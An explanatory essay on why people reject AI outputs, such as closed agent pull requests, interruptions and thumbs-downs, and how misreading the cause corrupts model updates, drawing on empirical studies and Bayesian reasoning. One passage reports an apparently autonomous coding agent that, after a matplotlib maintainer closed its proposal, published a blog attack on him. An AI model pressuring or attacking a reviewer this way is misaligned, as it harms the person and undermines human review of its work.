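# Inferring Why a Human Rejected an AI Output Before Updating On It

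## What a rejection is and the four things it can mean

Many AI systems change in response to the outputs people reject. A user gives an answer a thumbs-down, an editor rewrites a draft, or a programmer closes a proposed code change, and developers or an automated process then alter the system so that people are more likely to approve of its next output. A *rejection* here means that a person declines, overrides or corrects an AI output, or ranks it below another. An *update* is any lasting change that feedback causes in a system, whether to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a second model that scores its outputs, the preferences it stores about a user, or its instructions. Turning a rejection into an update requires inferring why the person rejected the output, and a wrong inference can make the system worse.

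Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can read a codebase, edit files and run tests on its own, proposes upgrading a library that a software project relies on and other people maintain. Such upgrades are dull and slightly risky work, because the new version may lack functions that the project's code calls. *LLM Agents for Automated Dependency Upgrades* (Tawosi, Alamir and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents built for this job at J.P. Morgan, which read a library's migration documentation, find the affected places in a Java codebase and rewrite them. The agent in our example submits its upgrade as a pull request, the usual way of proposing a change to a project. The maintainer, who decides whether to accept it, closes it without comment.

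Any of these invented histories would end in that closure:

- The new version renamed a function that the project calls in three places. The agent had the migration guide, which lists the new name, and it fixed two of the three calls. This is *model error*: the output fails the person's goal although the model had the information it needed.
- One customer runs the project on an old server that cannot load the new version. The maintainer learned this on the phone, and no file mentions it. This is *missing context*: the model or the person lacked a fact that would have changed the output or the verdict.
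- The upgrade works, and nobody doubts it. The agent's operator wants every library current; the maintainer prefers old libraries whose bugs are familiar, and would go on preferring them after an hour's argument. These are *differing values*, a disagreement about what is good that remains when everyone has the same facts.
- The maintainer would like to have the upgrade, but the company has frozen all changes until Friday's release. This is *human constraint*: a limit of time, authority, money, rules or capacity stops a person accepting work they would otherwise accept.

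The project's log reads the same in each case.

### The forms a rejection takes

Closing a pull request is one form among many. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts feedback by what the person intends (to evaluate, to instruct or to describe) and by whether the person expresses it explicitly or implicitly. In Microsoft's guidance for designers of AI products, explicit feedback is information that a user intentionally provides to improve the system, and implicit feedback is whatever the system gathers from the user's actions. A closure is mostly of the implicit sort. The maintainer wanted to be rid of the proposal and had no thought of teaching anybody. The common forms each leave something different open:

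- A thumbs-down attaches to a whole output and does not mark the part at fault. Microsoft warns that users may not know what the options mean or which item they are rating, and that people with moderate views tend not to vote. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public tool that comments on research papers, where users voted on 690 of 27,587 comments. The tool also had a button for marking a comment as resolved. Users clicked it on 41% of the comments they had disliked and 24% of those they had liked, probably because it doubled as a way of waving a comment off.
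- When an output loses a comparison, the person liked the other one better. Both may be excellent or useless, and whatever the two have in common goes unjudged. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, picture a robot with one route across a rug and another around it. Choosing the way around is evidence against walking on rugs. It is no evidence about the destination, since both routes get there.
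- An edit shows what the person wanted in that spot, which is more than most forms do. Whether it was a repair, house style or a passing whim stays open, and so does whether it should carry over to the next document.
- An interruption marks a moment. In the real coding sessions collected in *SWE-chat* (2026), the step by which the agent leaves its planning mode makes up 0.1% of all its tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before a user breaks in. People often stop an agent just as it starts on its plan, and the timing alone cannot separate a bad plan from a sudden recollection. Some interruptions are not rejections at all. Anthropic studied what triggers them in its coding agent Claude Code, and the reasons relayed in Darwin's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents* include users who had simply had enough help to carry on alone.
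- A closed proposal leaves nearly everything open unless someone explains it, and often nobody does. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read 654 rejected pull requests and found no clear reviewer feedback in about two thirds of them. A few closures have no person behind them. The coding agent Devin closes its own proposals after a week of inactivity, and a count of "rejected" proposals will include those.
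- In an override the person does something other than what the system recommended, or switches it off. Jeon and colleagues treat the off switch as a choice between letting the robot finish and freezing it where it stands. The person preferred the freeze to what was coming. What they would have liked best remains unknown.
- A physical push moves a robot's arm off its path. Jeon and colleagues read it as a preference for a nearby smooth path through the new position. The push has a direction and a size, but an arm too close to the laptop and an arm too close to someone's face may get the same shove.

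Even deciding that a rejection took place requires judgement. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, has a language model label user pushback as corrected, rejected, interrupted or redirected. It does not count a message as pushback if the message adds information the agent could not have had. That rule is reasonable for simulating users, but it would exclude many cases of missing context from a count of why people reject outputs. Tone can also hide a rejection. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small language model that learns from its users' reactions, a teacher model wrote 6,506 such reactions and then classified them. It mistook about half of its own polite complaints and sarcastic remarks for approval.

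### How a rejection becomes an update

A common route from a rejection into a model's weights runs through comparisons. Developers collect pairs of outputs with a record of which one a person preferred, and fit a *reward model*: a model trained on human judgements to score outputs, whose scores then serve to train another model. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

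P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(a) is the score of output a, and σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

The Bradley-Terry formula is a special case of a model from Jeon and colleagues, in which a person chooses an option c from a set C with probability proportional to exp(β·r(c)). Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, the probability of choosing a is exp(β·r(a)) / (exp(β·r(a)) + exp(β·r(b))). Dividing top and bottom by exp(β·r(a)) gives σ(β·(r(a) − r(b))), which is Bradley-Terry when β is 1.

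This lets them treat a single rejection as a comparison too, provided someone can say what the rejected thing was compared with. For punishment, they take the alternative to be whatever the person had expected, because experiments found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. The maintainer's closure would then mean that the maintainer preferred what they had expected to the upgrade they got, and that might have been a tidier upgrade or leaving the old version alone.

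Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become more probable. The usual version minimises −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), summed over the pairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward model scored the upgrade at 2.0 and leaving things alone at 0.5. It gave a merge a probability of σ(1.5), about 0.82, but the maintainer closed the proposal. The training step pushes the upgrade's score down and the alternative's up, each in proportion to that 0.82. If the model had given a merge a low probability, the push would have been small. The size of the push depends on the probability the model gave the maintainer's choice, not on the reason for that choice, so the half-finished rename and the release freeze produce the same correction. The same weights also score every other proposal, so the scores of other upgrades are likely to drop too.

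The reward model then trains the *policy*, the model that produces the outputs. The policy generates many attempts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. No person looks at most of those attempts, so a mistaken lesson in the reward model can shape much of the policy's behaviour before anyone notices.

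*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes an example from a deployed chat product. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question, then gave one to the concrete answer that followed. Models trained to predict these ratings came to favour wordy answers over clarifying questions. After a failed attempt to train the policy directly against such models, the developers stopped doing so and kept the models as extra scores for ranking candidate answers.

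*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single edit can serve as a preference for the edited text over the original, as a supervised label to imitate, or as a cost that measures how much work the person had to do. The paper proves that learning from each has different trade-offs, which depend on the user, the data and the class of model. In its two test domains, a combination worked better than any one of them alone.

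Weights are also only one of the things a developer can change:

- The instructions. A project can write "no library upgrades in release week" into the file that agents read before they start. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found rules for AI contributors in such files in 34 of the 2,000 most popular repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub.
- The knowledge base, meaning the documents that the system can consult. The fact about the customer's old server could go there.
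- The user profile. The system in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) infers from a person's edits what that person tends to want, and uses the inferred preferences when it writes the next draft. It leaves the weights alone.
- Nothing. The small model in *Learning through Discernment* learns from a reaction only if the reaction first passes as a clear verdict. "I said size 9" passes, and the model tries again with orders to change only what the user asked for. A vague reply does not pass, and the model learns nothing from it.

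Which of these suits a given rejection depends mostly on its cause.

### Four tests

Each cause has a counterfactual test: change one thing about the situation, in imagination or in fact, and see whether the rejection stands.

The test for model error is whether an informed reviewer with the maintainer's goal but no constraints would also reject the upgrade. If so, the fault lies in the output. The half-finished rename fails this test because the third call crashes no matter who reads the code. But an informed reviewer would also reject the upgrade that breaks the customer's server, even though the agent had no way of knowing it would. A rejection therefore counts as model error only if the model also had the relevant information, so it makes sense to run the context test first.

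When a rejection comes from missing context, supplying the missing fact changes either the output or the verdict, depending on who lacked it. If the agent learns about the old server, it changes its output by dropping the upgrade or keeping a compatible version for that customer. If instead the maintainer hasn't heard about a security hole in the old library that became public this morning, telling the maintainer changes the verdict, and the output stays the same. An update that counts this second closure against the upgrade punishes the agent for being better informed than its reviewer.

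The test for differing values is whether the disagreement remains after all the relevant facts have been shared. For example, the maintainer who likes old libraries has read the release notes and agrees that the new version is faster, but still rejects the output.

The test for human constraint is whether the person accepts the same output once the limit is lifted. For example, a maintainer who rejected an upgrade during a freeze merges it unchanged when the freeze ends. Unlike most of the other tests, this one often happens without anyone arranging it. If someone reopens a proposal after a release and merges it unchanged, that is decent evidence that a constraint caused the original rejection.

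The choice formula from Jeon and colleagues helps show what goes wrong when a learner ignores these differences. By Bayes' rule, the learner's belief about the scores r after seeing a choice from the set of options C should be proportional to P(choice | r, C) × P(r), its earlier belief weighted by how well each possible scoring explains the choice. Under a freeze, merging was never in C. Closing was the only option, so its probability is 1 whatever the scores are, and the learner's belief about the upgrade should not change. A learner that wrongly includes merging in C concludes that the upgrade was bad. Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner may get an implicit set of options wrong because nobody observes it.

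The other causes affect other parts of the expression. A maintainer who lacks a fact scores the result they imagine instead of the one that would follow. When values differ, there is no single r, and a reward model that pools two maintainers' choices may produce scores that neither would endorse. When the agent lacked the fact, the low score is accurate for this upgrade, but it depends on a fact that the reward model also lacks, so the model also gives low scores to similar upgrades for customers with modern servers. Treating the closure as a low score for this kind of work is fully correct only when the cause is model error.

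### Hard cases

A maintainer may reject a correct patch because it is too large to review. Nakashima and colleagues found this reason in agents' pull requests but not in their human sample, though the numbers are small. In one case the contributor apologized, withdrew the proposal and promised to split it into several smaller ones. By the test this is a constraint, because the maintainer would accept the patch if they had a free month to review it. The agent can still learn from the rejection, because it (or whoever directed it) chose the size. A rejection due to a constraint doesn't count against the content of the work, but the same content might have fitted the limit if it had been packaged differently. The classification can also change. Once the project's instructions state a maximum size, the next oversized patch is an error, because the agent had the information it needed.

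A project rule against AI-written code is harder to classify. For the individual maintainer, the rule is simply a constraint, but the project's refusal depends on the reasons behind the rule. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) examined the policies of 209 open-source projects and found 42 bans. It traces 18 mainly to code quality and the burden of maintenance, 16 to legal doubt about the copyright in generated code, and 8 to ethical principle.

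Limited reviewing capacity is a constraint. The legal doubt is an unusual case of missing context, because neither side knows the missing fact. The ethical bans rest on values. The postmarketOS project, which develops an operating system for phones, objects to the working conditions and energy use behind the models, and a flawless patch would not address those objections. Robles and German expect better tools or clearer law to win over some projects, but they expect the ethical objectors to be less likely to change their minds, as the tests would suggest.

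The policy in *docs/devel*, the developer documentation of the widely used machine emulator QEMU, was to decline anything believed to derive from AI-generated content. A proposed patch would relax that ban, and Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions* reports that the remaining limits are meant to manage legal risk and reviewers' workload. Hora and colleagues found that bans are the exception, with 14.9% of 281 policies forbidding AI in code contributions and 83.3% permitting or encouraging it.

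People also reject outputs that are correct but unwelcome. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* used a language model to sort the 283 disliked comments by likely reason, and the model classed 63 as correct points that the author had dismissed. (The researchers checked a sample by hand and thought some of these points were minor.) An informed reviewer with the same goal would not reject a correct and important point, so this is not model error, but any of the other three explanations could apply. An author who did not see that the comment was right lacked context. One who saw that it was right but thought it did not matter has different standards. One who agreed but had two days left before a deadline was under a constraint, and so perhaps was one who could not bear to hear the criticism, if capacity includes that. The vote does not distinguish these cases, and a model that learns from all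 of them alike learns to withhold correct criticism.

The last case is real and had several causes. In February 2026, an apparently autonomous agent proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library, in response to an issue labelled as a good first one for newcomers (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. The agent's blog then carried an attack on him, which claimed that nothing was wrong with the code and that the only objection was to AI contributors (quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gave two reasons for his decision. The project requires a human in the loop for new code, to spare its volunteer reviewers, and it had set this issue aside to teach beginners. Later discussion added a third point,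 that the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine to be worth merging.

Applied one at a time, the tests give the wrong answer here. With unlimited reviewers, the project would still reserve the issue for beginners, and without the teaching purpose, the rule about humans would still apply. Neither change would bring acceptance, so neither a constraint nor a value appears to be the cause, although each was enough by itself. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Reversing the test solves the problem, because it removes all the other candidates and checks whether the remaining one would still produce the rejection.

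The fragility complicates the case differently. It was discovered after the closure, so it cannot have been the cause, but a reviewer who knew about it would have rejected the code. The error test applies to the output, and an output can fail it even if the reviewer rejected it for other reasons. It is also unclear whether the agent made an error. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself, described the solution and run the benchmarks before the agent arrived, so the fragility looks more like something neither side knew about. The agent's post was partly right about why the proposal was rejected but wrong about the proposal's merits.

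### Where the classes blur

Error is hard to separate from missing context when the model could have found a fact but did not. Nakashima and colleagues have a category for agents that could not reach private data or a separate repository, and those are clearly cases of missing context. Cases where the agent never opened a file containing the relevant note, or never asked a question, are harder to classify. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), the most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. Respondents who gave that reason were also more likely to want the agent to check with them when instructions were ambiguous, which suggests that some of the misunderstandings began with the instructions. A workable rule is to count a case as error when the agent had enough information to see that it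 should look or ask. Under that rule, as agents gain better search tools and more freedom to ask questions, cases will move from missing context to error even if the code the agents write stays the same.

Values and constraints are hard to tell apart because how much time someone has for a task depends on their priorities. Robles and German describe review as an investment, which a maintainer makes when they expect a contribution to be worth more than the effort of examining it. "No time" then means no time for something of this value. The constraint test works only when the extra resources are specific and limited, such as one more free afternoon or a second reviewer. With unlimited time and money, nearly anyone would accept nearly anything harmless, so every preference would look like a constraint.

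Differing values are also the explanation left when the others have failed. Two people never share all the facts, so this explanation is provisional as long as they have relevant facts left to exchange. The maintainer who distrusts new libraries, for example, may be thinking of a bad upgrade ten years ago that nobody has asked about.

Some closures fit none of the classes well. For example, an agent's upgrade may be sound but rejected because a colleague merged an identical one an hour earlier. That could count as missing context (the agent did not know) or a constraint (the project needs only one), but neither label helps a learner much. Studies of real rejections use different categories. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorts 600 rejections by the level at which the problem appeared, and groups unwanted features, duplicates and changes sent to the wrong branch at the level of the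 pull request. An unwanted feature might reflect a difference in taste or a roadmap that the agent never saw. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, separate failures of the agent from workflow reasons, such as duplication and inactivity, and use a third label, "unknown", for closures with no observable reason. The library upgrade would get that label if we knew none of its four possible histories.

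## How often each cause occurs in practice

Researchers have counted reasons for rejection mostly in software, because public pull requests leave a record that anyone can reread. Peralta and colleagues' count best separates the agent's faults from other causes. They started with 11,048 closed pull requests by five coding agents, in GitHub repositories with at least 500 stars. They dropped 1,249 that only bots had reviewed, which left 9,799 that they call human-reviewed, and sampled 353 rejected and 364 merged ones. Two people independently read each pull request and looked for a reason in the comments, the automated test results and the circumstances of the closure. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.90 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

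The 353 rejections fell into rough thirds:

- Agent failure: 126, or 35.7%. Automated checks failed, or a reviewer wrote that the change did not work.
- Workflow: 110, or 31.2%. The proposal duplicated another one, a newer one had replaced it, it had sat inactive, someone had opened it only as a test, or it was in the wrong place.
- No visible reason: 117, or 33.1%.

The paper's data don't settle whether agent failures were the main driver of rejection, though it concludes that they were not. The share of agent failures in this sample could be anywhere from 35.7% (126/353), if none of the 117 unexplained closures were agent failures, to 68.8% (243/353), if all of them were. Sampling error widens that range to about 31% to 74%. The data do show that nearly a third of the rejections had a visible cause other than the agent's work, so a system that treats every rejection as the agent's mistake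 will misread at least that many.

The split also varies between agents. Of Devin's 153 rejected proposals, 24.2% were agent failures and 45.1% had workflow causes. For OpenAI's Codex, with 113 rejections, the figures were 47.8% and 16.8%. The data don't show which agent made more mistakes, even though 46% of Devin's proposals in the larger set were rejected, against 29% of Codex's. Multiplying each rejection rate by the share of visible agent failures puts such failures at about 11% of all Devin's proposals and 14% of Codex's. If every unexplained closure were also an agent failure, the figures would be 25% and 24%, so the two ranges overlap almost completely.

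Part of Devin's workflow share probably arises because it automatically closes inactive proposals. Nakashima and colleagues attribute 32.1% of Devin's rejections to inactivity, compared with 0.9% of Codex's. A developer who trained Devin on its raw rejections would penalize some proposals because they timed out.

### How much of the record is silent

Other studies found that even more rejections went unexplained. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, examined 92 rejected proposals that developers had made with Claude Code in early 2025, and 59 of them (64.1%) had no explanation. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, chose bug fixes because they expected them to be rejected more for technical faults than for taste, but still found no clear reason for 151 of 306 rejections. Qi, Li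 and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, report that 61% of rejections of fixes meant to make software faster had no stated reason.

The estimates differ partly because researchers accept different things as a reason. Nakashima and colleagues looked for a reason in the review discussion and found none for 82.6% of rejected Codex proposals. Peralta and colleagues also counted failed checks as reasons, and found none for 35.4%. A failed check is a decent clue, but a maintainer who closes a proposal with a failed test may never have looked at the test.

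When maintainers reject code, they leave out feedback almost as often for people as for AI agents, so their silence is mostly not a reaction to AI. Nakashima and colleagues found no feedback on 69.0% of agents' rejected proposals and 62.4% of those without an agent label. The second group had only 109 proposals, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why commented rejections show more errors

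*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises a study by Hindi and colleagues, which found that most rejected proposals had no inline comment, the kind that a reviewer attaches to a particular line. A researcher might reasonably study only the rejections with review comments, and the study found that functional failures (code that does not do its job) dominated among those.

The two findings are connected because reviewers comment on a line only after reading the code, not when they close a duplicate or have no time to read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that errors cause 30 of 100 rejections, and that reviewers comment on 18 of those 30 and on 7 of the other 70. Errors then account for 72% of the commented rejections (18 of 25) but only 30% of all rejections.

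In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, the share of rejections caused by faulty code depends on whether rejections with no identifiable reason are counted. The paper covers 600 rejections, of which 38 had disappeared from GitHub by the time of the analysis and 228 had closed with no meaningful human involvement. Faults in the code, mostly failed builds and tests, accounted for 133, which is 24% of the 562 rejections the researchers could still read but 40% of the 334 with an identifiable reason.

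Watanabe and colleagues conclude that rejections stem mainly from project context and not from flaws in the code. They base this on the 33 rejections that came with some feedback, of which 11 lost out to another solution and 4 had technical faults. The two coders who classified the reasons agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49). Another 59 rejections came with no feedback, so the 33 are weak evidence about rejections in general.

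### What the silent closures may contain

Some of them surely hide errors. Qi and colleagues re-ran 23 rejected performance fixes whose descriptions reported a measured improvement, and reproduced the improvement in only 6. This was a pilot with three runs per fix, mostly on agent-built workloads, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

But maintainers had also merged fixes that fell short. Of 30 merged fixes that the researchers re-ran, 18 delivered the promised improvement, 3 delivered a smaller one, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. Acceptance was more closely associated with the repository's history than with the content of the fix. The acceptance rate rose from 31–37% to 70% with the agent's track record in the repository, and from 33% to 84% with the share of other agent proposals that the repository had previously merged. The researchers detected no such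 difference in the coded content, descriptions, tests or measurements, although merged fixes deleted a larger share of the lines they changed. So a fix rejected without explanation may well be faulty, even if the fault was not why it was rejected.

Library upgrades like the one in the opening example are often refused for reasons other than their quality, such as going stale or being replaced by a newer update. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) studied changes to the files that describe an organisation's servers, networks and permissions. Maintainers merged agent-assisted upgrades 11.6 percentage points less often than purely human ones in the same repositories. Of the ten refused agent-assisted upgrades that the researchers read, automation had closed four as stale, and newer updates had replaced another three.

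Ten cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a large gap in acceptance can arise with few objections to the work itself. Across all the infrastructure changes, maintainers explicitly refused the change in only 2.8% of rejections when a person had submitted an agent's work, and 6.4% when the proposal openly came from an agent. Most rejections in both groups had no stated reason (54.0% and 75.4%).

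### Evidence on human constraints

Constraints are hard to count because a maintainer who is short of time may not explain a rejection. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) cites earlier research on human contributions, which found that proposals stall when contributors do not answer comments or maintainers do not follow up, and that many of these unfinished proposals are valid.

The most direct evidence for AI-generated work comes from Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*. They searched 10,000 popular repositories for proposals that maintainers had marked as "slop", a dismissive word for low-value generated content. They found 1,786 in 76 repositories, and coded the reasons in the 1,779 that were still available. Several of the reasons that maintainers gave concern rules or reviewing capacity:

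- 141 broke the project's policy on AI, which in some projects asks only for disclosure or a description in the contributor's own words.
- 67 lacked evidence that anyone had tested the change, which leaves the testing to the maintainer.
- 37 were an unreasonable size, either too big to review or too small to be worth the trouble.

Maintainers rejected another 117 because they looked AI-generated. The largest group, 439, had no stated reason. (The paper's abstract says most had none, but the share in its table is about a quarter.) Half of the proposals closed without a merge were closed within about six hours. The researchers think the silence is consistent with fatigue, but they also mention that maintainers may have a policy of not answering such proposals or may discuss them in private channels. Two repositories supplied about 42% of the sample, and without them the unexplained group shrinks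 to 100, so silence may partly be a custom of particular projects.

Maintainers had already labelled these proposals as slop, so the figures cannot show what share of all rejections comes from constraints. The pressure is growing, though, with 62 such proposals in the sample from January 2026 and 335 from July.

Constraints also appear under other headings. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* counts 24 "unwanted features", but the maintainer in one of its examples may have wanted the feature and objected only to the size of the change, writing, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". Watanabe and colleagues describe a contributor who withdrew their own proposal, though the code may have been fine, because they were not confident they could check Claude's output.

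### Why people interrupt an agent

An interruption catches a person's reaction while the work is still going on, so the reason is often in the next message. The figures in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) come from a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
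| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or committing | 7% |
| To change the requirements mid-task | 5% |

These add up to 68%, and the published list is not exhaustive.

The largest category mixes two of the four causes, missing context and error. A user might tell the agent that the test database is read-only, which the agent may have had no way to find out, or that it has edited the wrong file. Anthropic does not divide the 32% between these causes, so missing context could account for nearly all of it or hardly any. The second category is mixed too. Slowness is a problem because the user's time is limited, while excessive work may be an error or a difference in taste.

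A model also did the classifying. Claude analysed each interruption with the surrounding session and grouped similar reasons, and Anthropic's researchers then merged some of the groups and edited their names. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, which matters because models can classify reasons poorly even when they agree with one another. Barrak and colleagues had two models from different companies label refused proposals, and both labelled most of the explicit maintainer rejections "unclear". The main model's labels suggested that 5.3% of refused human proposals were never meant for merging, but a correction based on human readings raised the estimate to 28.7%.

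The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of quality. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. The experienced users also more often let the agent run without approving each action, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from approving steps to watching and stepping in. A learner that treated each interruption as a bad mark would wrongly conclude that the agent did worse work for experienced users.

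### Sorting the findings into the four causes

None of these studies used the four causes as its categories. Sorting the published categories by their definitions gives a rough translation, as percentages of the agents' rejected proposals that the researchers could read:

| Study | Model error | Missing context | Differing values | Human constraint | Fits none clearly | No visible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
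| Peralta and colleagues | 35.7 | not separated | not separated | not separated | 31.2 | 33.1 |
| *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* | 25.6 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 27.6 | 40.6 |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 4.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 23.1 | 69.0 |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 14.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 49.3 |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 4.3 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 25.0 | 64.1 |

Many of the classifications are debatable. Unwanted features count as differing values here, although at least one was rejected for its size. Proposals that misunderstood the task count as missing context, although some of those agents probably had clear instructions. The error column is the least trustworthy because it includes every failed test, even when the agent couldn't have known what would break it. Some of those failures were certainly due to missing context.

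Missing context, differing values and human constraint never account for more than 4.3% each. These low shares don't show that the causes are rare, because a broken build shows up on the page automatically, while a customer's phone call, a dislike of new libraries or a maintainer's tiredness shows up only if someone writes it down. The 32% in Anthropic's figures is compatible with the tiny shares of missing context in pull requests, because a user who interrupts an agent usually wants it to continue and so has a reason to supply the missing fact, while a maintainer who closes a pull request often just wants it gone.

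The cases that fit none of the causes are mostly these:

- Duplicates and replacements. These raise the same difficulty as the upgrade that a colleague had already merged.
- Inactivity. The person may have been too busy, or may have disliked the proposal and let it expire. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* puts many such closures with the unreviewed proposals, while the other studies treat inactivity as a reason, which moves cases between the last two columns.
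- Tests and experiments. The person who opened the proposal never meant anyone to merge it.
- Breakdowns of the service. Abujadallah and colleagues attribute 26 of their 306 cases to the agent's provider, including dead sessions and rate limits. Some of these proposals contained no code to judge.
- Verdicts on the sender. In the slop study, maintainers gave the contributor's profile as the reason for 82 proposals, for example when a new account had opened several in a short time.

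### What the samples leave out

The studies are not fully independent, because four of the five in the table, and the performance study, draw on AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests. Nakashima and colleagues used a version covering January to August 2025, and the Claude Code proposals that Watanabe and colleagues studied date from February to April of that year. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so errors may now cause a smaller share of rejections. Maintainers also face far more generated proposals, which would increase the share caused by constraints. No later study has repeated the hand count on current agents, so the old percentages should not serve as estimates for them.

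All the pull request studies also cover public repositories, most of them fairly popular. In a company, the reviewer may sit next to the person who gave the agent its task and explain the rejection aloud. The people involved would then understand the reasons better, but researchers would have even less of a written record to study.

Chat differs even more from these samples. A person who dislikes an answer has no proposal to close and can rephrase the question or leave. The large workflow group has no obvious counterpart in chat, since nobody else is submitting the same answer to the same queue. Most chat answers also lack the automated tests that supplied much of the evidence for model error in code. For essays, advice and other work that people judge partly by taste, differing values could plausibly account for a much larger share of rejections than they seem to in software, but none of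 these samples shows how much larger.

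## Why a rejection alone does not reveal its cause

Counts of past reasons give a starting guess about why someone rejected an output. To judge a particular rejection, a developer has to combine that guess with whatever the record shows about the case. Bayes' rule does this for causes just as it does for scores:

P(cause | rejection, evidence) ∝ P(rejection, evidence | cause) × P(cause)

P(cause) is the *prior*, which is how common the cause is among rejections in general. The other factor on the right is the *likelihood*, which is how probable this rejection and this evidence would be if that cause were at work. ∝ means "proportional to". One multiplies the two factors for each cause, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1.

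Any of the four causes is enough to produce a rejection, so the rejection alone does not change their relative probabilities. Without other evidence, the formula returns the prior.

### One rejection rate, many explanations

Collecting more rejections doesn't solve this. Suppose a maintainer rejects a proposal whenever it contains an error or a constraint blocks it. Errors occur with probability e, and constraints occur independently with probability c. A proposal gets through only if it escapes both, so rejections occur at rate 1 − (1 − e)(1 − c). These invented rates all give the same result:

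| Error rate e | Constraint rate c | Rejection rate | Rejected proposals that contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 40% | all |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 40% | half |
| 0 | 0.4 | 40% | none |

Any other pair with (1 − e)(1 − c) = 0.6 would fit as well. Statisticians call e and c *non-identifiable* here because even with a million closures, the developer could establish the 40% rejection rate but not which row is true. If the top row is true, the agent needs fixing, but if the bottom row is true, it has made no mistakes and training it on the closures could only make it worse.

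A different kind of observation would distinguish the rows. A reviewer with no constraints could check a random sample of all the proposals for errors, which measures e directly. Or the developer could resubmit the rejected proposals unchanged after the constraint lifts. The maintainer would accept none of them in the top row, half in the middle row and all in the bottom row. Comparing rejection rates during and after a freeze would also work, provided the agent's work is equally good in both periods.

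Checking only the accepted proposals would be useless, because in this model they contain no errors in any row. Real records, however, list some flawed proposals as accepted. In 28 of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, a reviewer had added commits before merging, often to supply missing tests or follow the project's conventions.

### A worked update

With the unexplained closures left out, Peralta and colleagues' counts give a prior of 53% for error and 47% for workflow. Suppose the automated tests failed on a new rejected proposal, and that this happens with probability 0.6 when the cause is an error and 0.1 when it is workflow. (These likelihoods, and the ones below, are invented.)

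- Error: 0.53 × 0.6 = 0.318
- Workflow: 0.47 × 0.1 = 0.047

The probability of error is 0.318 / (0.318 + 0.047), or about 87%.

Suppose the only evidence is that the maintainer closed the proposal without comment, which happens with probability 0.3 after an error and 0.6 after a workflow problem. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities gives 0.159 for error and 0.282 for workflow, so the probability of error falls to about 36%. The evidence affects this result only through the ratio of the likelihoods, which is six to one in favour of error for the failing test and two to one in favour of a workflow problem for the silence.

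If a proposal has a failing test and a silent closure, multiplying in both ratios is right only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once the cause is known, and they may well not be. A maintainer who sees a failed test may say nothing because the failure already explains the closure. The silence then adds little, and the answer should stay closer to 87% than to the 77% that comes from multiplying in both ratios.

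The prior also fits silent closures poorly because it comes from cases with a visible cause, whereas most silent closures went into the unexplained group. If errors caused 30% of silent closures, the same calculation would give 18%, and if they caused 70%, it would give 54%. A developer also could not safely estimate the test likelihoods from these labels, because the annotators had counted failing tests as a sign of agent failure and the estimate would partly reflect that rule.

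### Behaviour cannot supply the missing assumptions

The likelihoods have to come from a model of the person that describes, for example, what a maintainer does on seeing a broken patch or during a freeze. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that such a model cannot be learned from behaviour alone, however much behaviour the learner observes.

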